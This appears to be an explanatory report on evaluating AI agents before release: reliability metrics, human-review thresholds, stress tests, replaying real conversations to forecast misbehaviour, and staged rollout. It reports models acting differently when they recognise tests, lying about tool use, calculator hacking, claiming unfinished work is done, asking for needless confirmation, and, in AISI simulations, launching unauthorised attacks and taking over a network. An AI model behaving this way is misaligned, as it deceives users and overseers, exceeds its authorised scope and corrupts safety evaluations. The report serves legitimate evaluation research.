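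The overall score rose slowly partly because of how Rabanser and colleagues calculated it. The score averages consistency, robustness and predictability but leaves out safety, because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. The fall in violations therefore doesn't raise it. Two of the three robustness measures were already close to their maximum for most models, so they had little room to improve. The best evidence that reliability has lagged is that outcome consistency was still low on both benchmarks.

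The errors in τ-bench show how much these results depend on the oracle, the procedure that decides whether a run failed. When Rabanser and colleagues included the 24 faulty tasks, the agents looked less accurate and often more overconfident. An agent that confidently gave the right answer was marked as failing if the answer key was wrong.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and that a different scaffold might change the results. The language model that judged violations can make mistakes, and other researchers could reasonably choose different measures. Turning off randomness may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in practice, since some agents need randomness to reach their best accuracy. The study did not include deliberate attacks. It also predates OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026,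 so it can't show whether the newest models follow the same pattern.

Separate tests of reliability are useful because two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, like the steady and erratic refund agents. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent with 100% accuracy would not need these tests, since an agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent. Agents are becoming more capable, but they point out that current models are far from 100% accuracy on realistic tasks and that researchers keep building harder benchmarks as models improve.

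The objection is stronger at higher accuracy. Two agents that both average 90% can differ by up to 31 percentage points in pass^5, but at 99.9% they can differ by only 0.4. Even then, high accuracy on the tested wording doesn't guarantee high accuracy on other wordings, and one agent's failures may be far more harmful than another's. An agent that overpays ten customers by $5 can have the same success rate as one that discloses ten customers' home addresses.

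### How much human review an agent needs

Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may still be a useful assistant if a person checks its work. Checking takes less effort if the agent's confidence helps the person find its failures.

Suppose the refund agent makes wrongful payments on 2% of its 10,000 daily requests, or 200 a day, and the retailer will tolerate 100. Clerks can review some of the decisions, and they make a wrongful payment on 1% of those they review. If the agent's confidence is informative, the 1,000 decisions with the lowest confidence might contain 120 of the 200 wrongful payments. Reviewing them leaves 80 among the other decisions and adds about ten by the clerks, for a total of 90. If the confidence is uninformative, those 1,000 decisions contain only about 20 of the wrongful payments, and the retailer has to review all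 10,000 to get the total down to 100.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, turn this calculation into a test. The team works at the AI data company Scale AI, and READY stands for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment. The test has five steps:

1. The organisation defines what counts as success and chooses a reliability target for the agent and its human reviewers together. It also states what a review costs and how often reviewers get a case right.
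2. The agent works through a representative set of cases on its own. The tester records whether each result was right and how confident the agent said it was.
3. The tester splits the cases at random into two halves and uses one half to choose a confidence threshold. Results at or above the threshold stand, and the rest go to a person. The tester picks the cheapest threshold that meets the target, usually with a safety margin.
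4. The tester freezes the threshold and applies it to the other half of the cases.
5. The agent qualifies only if the lower 95% confidence bound on the combined reliability reaches the target. If it fails, the tester can't adjust the threshold and try again on the same cases.

If the agent handles a share *c* of cases without review and gets a share *a* of those right, and reviewers get a share *h* of the rest right, the combined reliability is

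*R* = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

Chatrath and colleagues applied the method to 16 agents and 750 medical audits. In one kind of audit, the agent reads a patient's record and decides whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The team set a target of 76%, used a margin of five percentage points when choosing the threshold, and assumed that human reviewers would be right 90% of the time. Seven of the agents show the range of results.

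| Model in the agent | Accuracy without review | Share reviewed | Combined reliability | Lower bound | Qualifies at 76% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | yes |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% | yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | no |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 33.9% | 80.9% | 77.7% | yes |
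| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 61.9% | 87.4% | 85.1% | yes |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | only with full review |

The Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 agents are almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needs review on 147 of the 375 held-out cases, a third more than Sonnet 5's 111. The formula implies that Sonnet 5 was right on about 84% of the unreviewed cases, and GPT-5.4 on about 78%. Sonnet 5's confidence was also a better guide to whether it had succeeded. It was higher for a randomly chosen success than for a randomly chosen failure about 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4 and 50% for chance.

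Chatrath and colleagues chose this pair because the two agents had similar accuracy but differed in the quality of their confidence, so the comparison shows that such a gap can occur but not how often. The two agents also used different scaffolds, so their models may not explain the whole difference. Across all 16 agents, accuracy and discrimination were almost uncorrelated, which suggests that accuracy is generally a poor guide to how well an agent can flag its own mistakes.

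GLM-5.2 shows why the held-out test matters. It tied for the highest accuracy, needed the least review, and had an estimated reliability just above the target. But the lower bound on that estimate was 72.5%, so the evidence was too weak for it to qualify. Better reviewers couldn't have changed this result, because they would have seen only 10.9% of cases. Across the range of targets that Chatrath and colleagues tried, 95% of the chosen thresholds qualified with the five-point margin and only 46% without it.

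The share of cases that people must review can also be misleading. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence values were more informative, yet Qwen needed far more review. The available thresholds depend on the confidence values an agent gives, and Qwen's nearest suitable threshold produced a reliability well above the target. Gemini-3.1-Pro gave just five different values, and its only suitable threshold sent every case to a person. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing agents over a range of reliability targets.

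A weaker point is that the team assumed reviewers are right 90% of the time and did not measure it. The cases an agent is unsure about may be hard for people too. The team calculated that reviewers would have to be right 67.7% of the time for Sonnet 5 to qualify and 80.5% of the time for GPT-5.4, so Sonnet 5 would still qualify with much less accurate reviewers than the team assumed.

A target of 76% would be far too low for the retailer, as it would allow 2,400 wrong decisions a day. But to reach 85%, every agent in the study needed review on more than 90% of cases, and with reviewers who are right 90% of the time, no agent could exceed 90%. The number of test cases also limits how much reliability a test can show. Even if an agent had got all 375 held-out cases right, the lower bound on its reliability would have been only 99.2%. Any change to the model, scaffold or tools requires running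 the cases again.

### Stress tests for rare, severe failures

A stress test deliberately creates the conditions that cause the worst failures, because representative cases seldom include them. For example, the payment system might send a refund but time out before confirming it, which could lead the agent to pay again. The retailer might not find a single case of this in 3,000 past refund requests.

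Engineers already test the reliability of machines before release through accelerated testing. Pan and colleagues describe three ways to adapt it to AI: run far more tasks than normal use would produce, put errors or hostile content into the inputs, or worsen the operating conditions, for example with tool faults. The tests could also include corrupted memory or a tool the agent has no permission to use. Testers learn how the agent fails and whether the safeguards around it detect the failure, contain it and recover from it.

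As with the deliberately tricky refund requests described earlier, the tester has to weight a stress test's failure rate by how often its conditions arise in use, and also by how often the safeguards miss the failure:

rate in use = frequency of the conditions × failure rate under them × share of failures the safeguards miss

Suppose the refund agent pays twice in 30 of 100 simulated timeouts, and the retailer handles 10,000 requests a day. If one real request in 10,000 times out, and a separate check for duplicates catches 90% of double payments, the retailer can expect to make about one double payment a month. If one request in 100 times out during an outage and the check is down as well, the retailer can expect to make 30 a day. The same stress test result can therefore correspond to double-payment rates that differ by a factor of 1,000.

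Two agents can have the same safety score even if one's violations are more severe. Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score by multiplying the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtracting the result from 1. They count low-severity violations as 0.25 and high-severity ones as 1. An agent with low-severity violations in 4% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as an agent with high-severity violations in 1% of tasks. The retailer would probably prefer 400 trivial overpayments a day to 100 leaks of customers' data, so it needs to see the count at each level of severity.

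The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, stress-tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, using simulations that involved no live systems. In September 2026 AISI reported that the model carried out unauthorised attacks on other people's software more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-5.5 never completed an attack, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%.

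These percentages don't measure how often users will see attacks. AISI gave the models a security task, which most users never do, and switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such activity. GPT-6 Astra may also have noticed signs that its surroundings were simulated and behaved differently as a result. The test does show that the failure can happen. Unclear instructions don't fully explain it, because the model still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to state exactly what was in scope. The zero for GPT-5.5 doesn't show that it would never attack. Fifty runs without a failure, for example, would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 5.8% under the same conditions.

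A stress test can compare models under the same conditions, but even their ranking may change under other conditions. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful actions, such as unauthorised transactions, in realistic browsing and office work. In Astra's system card, a document about the model's capabilities and safety, OpenAI also describes Astra as better at staying within its authorised scope.

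The two sets of results are compatible if Astra does better in ordinary work and worse in the situation that AISI simulated. For example, a new refund agent might fail on 0.1% of ordinary requests and 30% of hostile ones, while the old agent fails on 0.2% and 6%. The new agent fails less often overall if fewer than about one request in 240 is hostile. If failures on hostile requests do more damage, the old agent may be the better choice even when hostile requests are rarer than that.

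It can be hard to tell whether a stress test's rate is too high or too low. In a later AISI test of attack capability, GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a simulated company network in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. But AISI noted that a better scaffold, a larger budget or help from a person could have improved the models' results. An official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

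Testers can learn more from each run if they record how far it went towards a severe failure. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) is AISI's study of an incident during its own testing of several models. It describes five stages of increasingly unauthorised behaviour, from investigating an outside party to attempting an attack. An agent that often reaches the fourth stage deserves more concern than one that never passes the first, even if neither has completed an attack.

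Past incidents are useful for stress tests because they include failures a tester might not imagine. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) rebuilds publicly reported incidents as safe simulations, with fake credentials and local files in place of real accounts. Developers can run these before each release as regression tests, which check that known failures have not returned. A program checks the simulation's final state for harm, so an agent can't pass by falsely reporting success. The retailer could build its own collection from every trick that has fooled a refund agent. Such a collection can't include failures that no agent has yet produced, and AISI describes finding those as an urgent, unsolved problem.

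## How well pre-release tests predict behaviour in use

A stress test can show that the refund agent sometimes pays twice after a timeout. The retailer also needs a forecast of how many wrongful payments the agent will make in its first month. To find out whether a test gives good forecasts, a developer has to write the forecasts down before release and later compare them with what the agent actually did.

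OpenAI has compared pre-release forecasts with behaviour in use for several versions of ChatGPT. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replayed old conversations using each new model to forecast how often it would misbehave. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.5. For the newest model they studied, though, the forecasts were on average no better than assuming it would misbehave as often as its predecessor.

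### Why tests mispredict

According to Williams and colleagues, conventional tests predict behaviour in use poorly because they cover too little, they over-represent hard cases, and models can recognise them as tests.

Pre-release tests miss some failures because developers can only test for those they have thought of. Few people would think to test for calculator hacking, a failure introduced with GPT-5.1 in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures inevitably appear only once a model is exposed to the full range of real use.

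Failure rates on hard test cases can differ greatly from those in real use. One of OpenAI's standard test sets, Challenging Prompts, consists of real user messages that led earlier models to misbehave. GPT-5.4 produced harassing content in response to 21% of the harassment prompts, but in only 0.063% of its responses in real use. The two rates don't always rise and fall together, so a developer can't reliably correct for the difference. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate on prompts about violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in real use fell from 0.035% to 0.020% of responses.

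### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can bias a test in either direction, since a model may behave well to pass or badly because it recognises that nothing in the simulation is real.

If an agent behaves better when it thinks it is being tested, tests could greatly understate its failure rate. For example, a refund agent might make a wrongful payment on 0.1% of requests when it thinks it is being tested and on 1% otherwise. If it recognises 99% of test requests, the test will show a failure rate of about 0.11%, or 11 wrongful payments a day at a full-release volume of 10,000 requests. If it mistakes 5% of real requests for tests, it will make about 95 a day in use.

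Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness of being tested in three ways. They gave logs of its work to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each log came from a test or real use. They also used automated monitors to search GPT-5.2's written reasoning for remarks about being tested for alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) and for any reasoning about oversight, which they call metagaming.

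| | Traditional tests | Real traffic | Simulated traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the log as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% | 5.12% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests, 0% in others | 0.018% | 0.007% |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.84–76% | 0.12% | 0.076% |

The detector relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py". The real conversations it misclassified as tests mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

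Other models also recognise tests, though less reliably. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to separate 413 test logs from 333 logs of real use. Each model's score was how often it rated a randomly chosen test log as more test-like than a randomly chosen log of real use, so guessing would score 50%. The scores ranged from 76% to 89%, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones. The gap from OpenAI's near-perfect separation may reflect a different mix of tests and conversations.

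A model that recognises a test when asked may not notice one unprompted. Li and colleagues treat how often a model recognises tests when asked as an upper limit on how often it notices them unprompted, provided it answers honestly, but no one has tested that assumption. Remarks about being tested in the model's reasoning give a lower limit, because a model can recognise a test without writing it down.

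The evidence suggests that models are becoming more aware of being tested. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research recalls an early model that mentioned a possible test in perhaps 1 or 2% of cases. He saw significantly stronger signs of this awareness in OpenAI's later model o3, and some of the training meant to improve alignment at least doubled them.

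There is also evidence that awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers altered a model's internal representation of being tested and its safety-related behaviour changed. OpenAI acknowledges that this awareness has already affected the results of alignment tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes how an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

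### Replaying real conversations

Deployment simulation addresses all three problems by testing a new model on real conversations between users and its predecessor. It has five steps:

1. The developer takes a random sample of recent conversations, cuts each one off after one of the user's messages, and discards the rest.
2. The new model writes the next response.
3. An automated audit searches the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that the developer isn't yet tracking.
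4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list and fixes a grading procedure for each. The share of responses that show a given misbehaviour is the forecast for that misbehaviour.
5. After release, the developer applies the same grading to the new model's real conversations and compares the results with the forecast.

If the retailer replays 20,000 past requests and the new refund agent makes wrongful payments on 30, the forecast is that 0.15% of requests will lead to wrongful payments, or 15 a day. If the finance team later counts 18 a day, the forecast was too low by a factor of 1.2.

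The random sample contains hard cases only as often as they occur in use, and real messages give the agent few signs that it is being tested. Replaying more conversations also improves coverage without anyone having to write new tests. But the audit still has to detect new failures.

Using the same grader before and after release keeps the comparison fair, but it can also hide the grader's errors. If the retailer's automated grader misses most wrongful payments, the predicted and recorded rates can match exactly and both be far too low.

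### What the forecasts got right

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, of which eleven involved content that OpenAI forbids, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others involved deception, such as lying about tool use. The sample was mostly ordinary consumer chat, because it excluded business customers, OpenAI's coding agent and conversations with attached files.

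Simulation succeeded most clearly at forecasting whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. For forbidden content, the team could compare it with an older method, Challenging Prompts, over three releases. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation got the direction right 12 times and Challenging Prompts 7 times. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremist content, where it found no failures in any model and so predicted no change. In real use, the rate of extremist content rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 responses between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

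A developer can't know before release which rates will change a lot, and simulation's advantage over Challenging Prompts shrinks when small changes are included. Over all 27 comparisons, simulation was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16. Both use real user messages, so this comparison mainly tests the benefit of a representative sample. It can't measure how much forecasts improve when models stop recognising tests.

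Simulation also forecast the rates themselves. Across 60 combinations of category and release, the logarithms of the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median error was a factor of 1.5.

The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some misbehaviours are a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that gets this broad order right will have a high correlation. Calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's rates.

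Unlike reusing old rates, replay can reveal a kind of failure that the old model never had. The team ran its audit on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations and found that it would have detected calculator hacking before release. This is limited evidence that the audit would catch other kinds, because calculator hacking was fairly common and was the only significant new misbehaviour the team knew of in the period.

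### Where the forecasts failed

The team's main planned test asked whether simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than assuming no change from GPT-5.2. If a misbehaviour occurs *K* times in *N* responses and the forecast rate is *p*, the forecast's penalty is

−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*

The penalty is smallest when the forecast equals the observed rate. Simulation had the lower penalty in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher. The test gave a p-value of 0.66, meaning if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to simulation about 66% of the time.

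A few categories show how uneven the forecasts were. The rates are per 100,000 responses.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Claiming unfinished work is complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
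| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would roughly triple, but it underestimated calculator hacking 21-fold. It forecast a rate of 1.7, compared with 11.0 for GPT-5.2, so the problem would have seemed nearly solved when it was about to triple. A retailer that underestimated by the same factor would plan for ten wrongful payments a day and get 210. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

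The penalty gives more weight to common misbehaviours, so the 2.5-fold error on invented facts added more to simulation's penalty than the 21-fold error on calculator hacking did. A developer that cares most about rare, serious failures might choose a different score.

Simulation predicted the new rate more closely than the old rate did in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but in only three of the nine where it changed by less. The old rate is therefore a sensible starting point, and simulation is mainly useful for warning of large changes, though it may sometimes miss one or raise a false alarm.

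Simulation outperformed numerical forecasts based on Challenging Prompts, with a lower penalty in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The team doesn't treat this as confirmation, because it corrected an error in those forecasts after seeing the results.

The timing also weakens the evidence a little. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, they improved their software and registered new forecasts before looking at the outcomes. They also corrected GPT-5.2's rate for invented facts from 74 to 267.7 per 100,000, because the error had made the assumption of no change look worse than it was. They published the results before and after each change, and simulation did not significantly improve on the old rates in any version.

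### Two sources of error

A replay can mispredict a new model's behaviour because it runs the model under unrealistic conditions, or because users have different conversations with the new model than they had with the old one. Williams and colleagues separated these two sources of error by replaying GPT-5.4 twice, once on GPT-5.2's conversations and once on GPT-5.4's own conversations after release.

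The same method would work for the refund agent. Suppose the new agent makes wrongful payments on 10 of every 10,000 requests when replayed on the old agent's traffic, 12 when replayed on its own traffic, and 36 in real use. The change from 10 to 12 comes from the new mix of requests. The change from 12 to 36 must come from the replay environment, because the agent and the requests are the same. The forecast is therefore too low by a factor of 3.6, which is 1.2 for the requests multiplied by 3 for the environment. If the two errors had gone in opposite directions, they would have partly cancelled out and made the forecast look better than it was.

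For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the replay environment. With a perfect one, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was software that generated responses differently from the live product, and says it has since fixed this. If the team is right, forecasts should improve, but the study has no second set of blind forecasts to confirm it.

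A developer can partly check the test environment before release by replaying the old model on its own past conversations. If a retailer's old refund agent makes 20 wrongful payments a day in real use but only 5 in the replay, the retailer should distrust the replay's forecast for the new agent too.

The mix of conversations affects the misbehaviour rate even when the model stays the same. In a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Changes to the model's standing instructions may explain some of this variation. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from long periods, and they now think that using only the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

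No full independent replication appears to have been published, and one would be difficult because OpenAI's conversations are private. But Li and colleagues tested a related question, whether a replayed conversation still carries traces of the model that wrote its earlier turns. They had six models judge how test-like real conversations seemed, using conversations that each of the six had produced. The model that wrote a conversation accounted for about 11% of the variation in these judgments. That share changed little when a judge rewrote up to nine of the last messages, staying between 8.4% and 11.3%.

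This finding raises a doubt about OpenAI's figure of 5.12%, because Williams and colleagues obtained it by replaying GPT-5.2 on its own conversations. In a real forecast, the new model continues a conversation that an older model began, and the change of style might reveal the replay. The effect may be small between successive models from one company, since Li and colleagues compared models from different companies. They also measured only how test-like the conversations seemed, not whether the traces changed the models' behaviour.

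### Simulating an agent's tools

Replay is harder for an agent because its actions depend on systems outside the conversation. If the retailer replays a refund request from March, the order may have been returned, refunded or deleted since then. If the new agent is connected to the live payment system, the test could also send real money to customers. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each result can affect what it does next.

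Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to invent the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 runs of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, from work by the company's own staff. GPT-5.4 had produced the original runs, GPT-5.5 was the new model, and another copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. The simulator had four aids:

- the log of the original run, so that it could return the same result when the new agent made the same call
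- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, where it could run commands that didn't need outside systems
- a searchable database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services, so that it could look up information without changing anything

To measure realism, the team showed a detector, also based on GPT-5.4, the real and simulated endings of the same run and asked which was real. Without the aids, it chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

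A score near 50% means that this detector could no longer tell the endings apart, but a better detector might. The team had refined the detector somewhat, improving its instructions and the simulator's in turn over eight rounds. However, the simulator and detector used the same underlying model, so both may have missed the same differences between the endings.

A simulation can look realistic and still give an inaccurate failure rate. If a simulated payment system always confirmed refunds, it would look right almost every time, but testers would miss every double payment caused by a timeout.

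More direct evidence comes from replaying GPT-5.4 on its own coding work. OpenAI reports that the misbehaviour rates in the replay matched the real ones to "just about" within the margin of error. This is easier than forecasting a new model's behaviour, because the old model is more likely to repeat its original tool calls and receive the recorded results. If a new agent makes different calls, the simulator has to generate more of the results. Williams and colleagues published forecasts for GPT-5.5 as a coding agent, but they didn't compare them with its later record.

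Tool errors may also affect evaluation awareness. In a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one participant said that unexpected errors can make a model suspect it is being tested, in real use as well as in simulation. Models mentioned being tested less often in replays without simulated tools than in real use. The participant thought this was because the replays lacked tool errors, which also made them less realistic.

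### A customer-service agent at Nubank

The bank Nubank has tested simulation on an agent much more like the refund agent. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) simulated both the customers and the tools for an agent that handles bank-card deliveries in Brazil. For each of four versions of the agent, they compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones. A language model graded all the conversations against the same five criteria.

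The simulation ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.74, which is weak evidence with only four versions. If the scores were unrelated, a correlation at least that high would occur about one time in eight. A simpler simulator, which relied on direct instructions to a language model, ranked the best version last.

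The simulated customers also wrote more than real ones. Among real customers, 89% wrote no more than 50 words in total, compared with 22% of simulated customers. When seven specialists read a mixture of 50 real and 50 simulated conversations, they identified 70% of the simulated ones.

Nubank used the simulator to choose which changes to try on real customers. After one model change, the share of customers who resolved their case without asking for a person rose by 8.8 percentage points in a live comparison. This suggests that an imperfect simulator can help find good candidates. But the live tests only included candidates that had passed the simulation, so they can't show how many good ones the simulator rejected.

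Alcobaça and colleagues also stopped the simulation before any action reached the bank's systems, so it could show the agent choosing the wrong card but not a fault in the system that carries out the order. A similar test of the refund agent would count wrong decisions to pay but miss duplicate payments made by the payment system.

### When there is no traffic to replay

Deployment simulation depends on conversations with a predecessor, so it helps least when the agent or its setting is new. A retailer replacing its refund agent has thousands of suitable requests to replay, while a start-up with no customers has none. A retailer launching its first agent could replay conversations with human clerks, but customers may write differently to a machine.

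Even when a new agent has a predecessor, old conversations can't show how people will use abilities that the old agent lacked. If the new refund agent can also change delivery addresses, the old traffic will contain few requests that test this. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show how well the method would work after a large change in what a model can do.

Public conversations are one possible substitute for private ones. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share their chats with ChatGPT. The resulting predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when using OpenAI's recent private conversations. The WildChat predictions were also right 64% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, compared with 50% for guessing.

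These results are encouraging for outside researchers who want to check a developer's claims about a chatbot. Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning, but hiding it from the grader raised the average error for deception and similar misbehaviour only from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

Public chats are much less useful for predicting how agents will behave. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) looked separately at six categories connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task. Prediction errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the rest. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, so few resembled a long task with tools.

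Simulating customers doesn't in principle require an earlier agent, but simulating them realistically still depends on data. Nubank set aside 4,000 real conversations to configure its simulators. For a start-up without such data, any wrong guess about its customers would affect every simulated conversation.

Replay also misses failures too rare to appear in the sample. OpenAI doesn't expect its current method to measure misbehaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At 10,000 requests a day, a failure that rare would occur about once every 20 days. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Developers need stress tests or extrapolation from near misses to study such failures.

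The start-up will have to deploy its first agent without a forecast of this kind, because its first realistic sample of requests has to come from its own customers. Once that agent has handled some live requests, the start-up can replay them with the second version to forecast how it will behave.

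## Releasing an agent in stages

A start-up that can only learn from its own customers can still limit how many of them its first agent serves and what the agent can do. In a staged release, the developer starts with tight limits and relaxes them as evidence comes in. Each stage is closer to full use, so it can reveal failures that earlier stages couldn't, but it also puts more money and people at risk.

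### The five stages

| Stage | What happens | What it can newly reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxed testing | The agent works in an isolated copy of the real systems, on past or invented tasks | Failures that testers think to look for, and how the agent copes with faults |
| Shadow mode | The agent receives live requests, and software records its actions without carrying them out | How it decides on the current mix of requests |
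| Internal deployment | The developer's own staff use the agent for real work | What its actions do to real systems |
| Limited release | The agent serves a small share of outside users or tasks | How customers respond to it, including dishonest ones |
| Full release | The agent serves everyone it was built for | Rare failures, and the effects of heavy use and organised abuse |

A sandbox never completely matches the real systems. Huo and colleagues note that testing an agent from the first request to the final outcome usually requires a deployed or nearly deployed environment, and that developers often lack realistic workloads before that stage.

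Shadow mode provides a lot of evidence at little risk. Clerks can keep deciding all 10,000 daily refund requests while the agent also decides them, which gives 300,000 agent decisions in 30 days. If the agent and the clerks disagree on 2% of requests, specialists have to settle 200 cases a day instead of checking 10,000, but they will miss any case where the agent and the clerk made the same mistake.

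The recording also becomes less informative after the agent's first action. If the agent asks a customer for a photograph of the damage, the software doesn't send the message, so nobody learns how the customer would have replied or what the agent would have done next. Shadow mode is therefore close to a complete test of an agent that makes one decision per request, but it may cover only the first few steps of an agent that takes 40.

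In internal deployment, the retailer's clerks use the agent on live requests and confirm each payment. The agent's actions are now real, so a timeout in the payment system can cause a double payment. The clerks aren't trying to trick the agent, but in a limited release, a customer may respond to a refusal by arguing, rewording the claim or trying again the next day.

### Limits on users, tasks and permissions

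The retailer can limit who uses the refund agent, which requests it handles, or what it can do. Each limit protects against different things and leaves a different gap in the evidence.

If the agent serves a random 1% of customers, it meets roughly the same mix of claims as it would at full release. It decides 100 claims a day, about five of them for damaged goods. If the retailer instead gives it every claim about a late parcel and no others, it decides 9,500 a day. After 30 days without a failure, the retailer could report a failure rate below about 1 in 95,000 for late parcels, but it would have learned nothing about damage claims.

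The $50 cap on each refund is a limit on permissions, and at 100 requests a day it limits the possible loss to $5,000 a day. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) places such limits in the agent's connections to its tools, where developers can give it only the permissions it needs and credentials that work only for a set purpose. But an agent that could never pay more than $50 has no record on larger refunds, which attract the most determined fraudsters. Raising the cap therefore starts a new stage, even if the number of customers stays the same.

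### What 1% of traffic can reveal

A retailer that sends 1% of its traffic to a new refund agent for 30 days would test it on about 3,000 requests. If the agent makes a wrongful payment once in 10,000 requests, it has about a 74% chance of getting through the trial without making one. At full release, it would make about one a day.

| True failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in the 30 days | Expected failures in the 30 days | Expected failures at full release |
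|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | almost 100% | 30 | 100 a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 3 | 10 a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% | 0.3 | 1 a day |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% | 0.03 | 1 every 10 days |

These chances assume that the finance team notices every failure. If it notices only one in five, the 26% falls to about 6%.

A limited release is good at catching bad agents before they make many wrongful payments. At 1% of traffic, an agent that fails once in 100 requests would make 30 wrongful payments in the month, compared with 3,000 at full release. A limited release is much worse at catching rarer failures. The agent has to decide about 30,000 requests to give a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 10,000. That takes 300 days at 1% of traffic, 30 days at 10%, or three days at full release.

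All three schedules involve the same number of requests, so the retailer should expect three wrongful payments in each. Going slowly still limits how many failures happen before anyone reacts. If the finance team takes a week to notice a problem, an agent that fails once in 100 requests makes seven wrongful payments in that week at 1% of traffic and 700 at full release.

### Rules for advancing and stopping

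The retailer should set the rules for each stage before that stage begins, because it will be tempted to bend them once it sees the results. The rules need to cover how many requests the agent must handle, how many failures of each kind the retailer will accept, and which events stop the release immediately.

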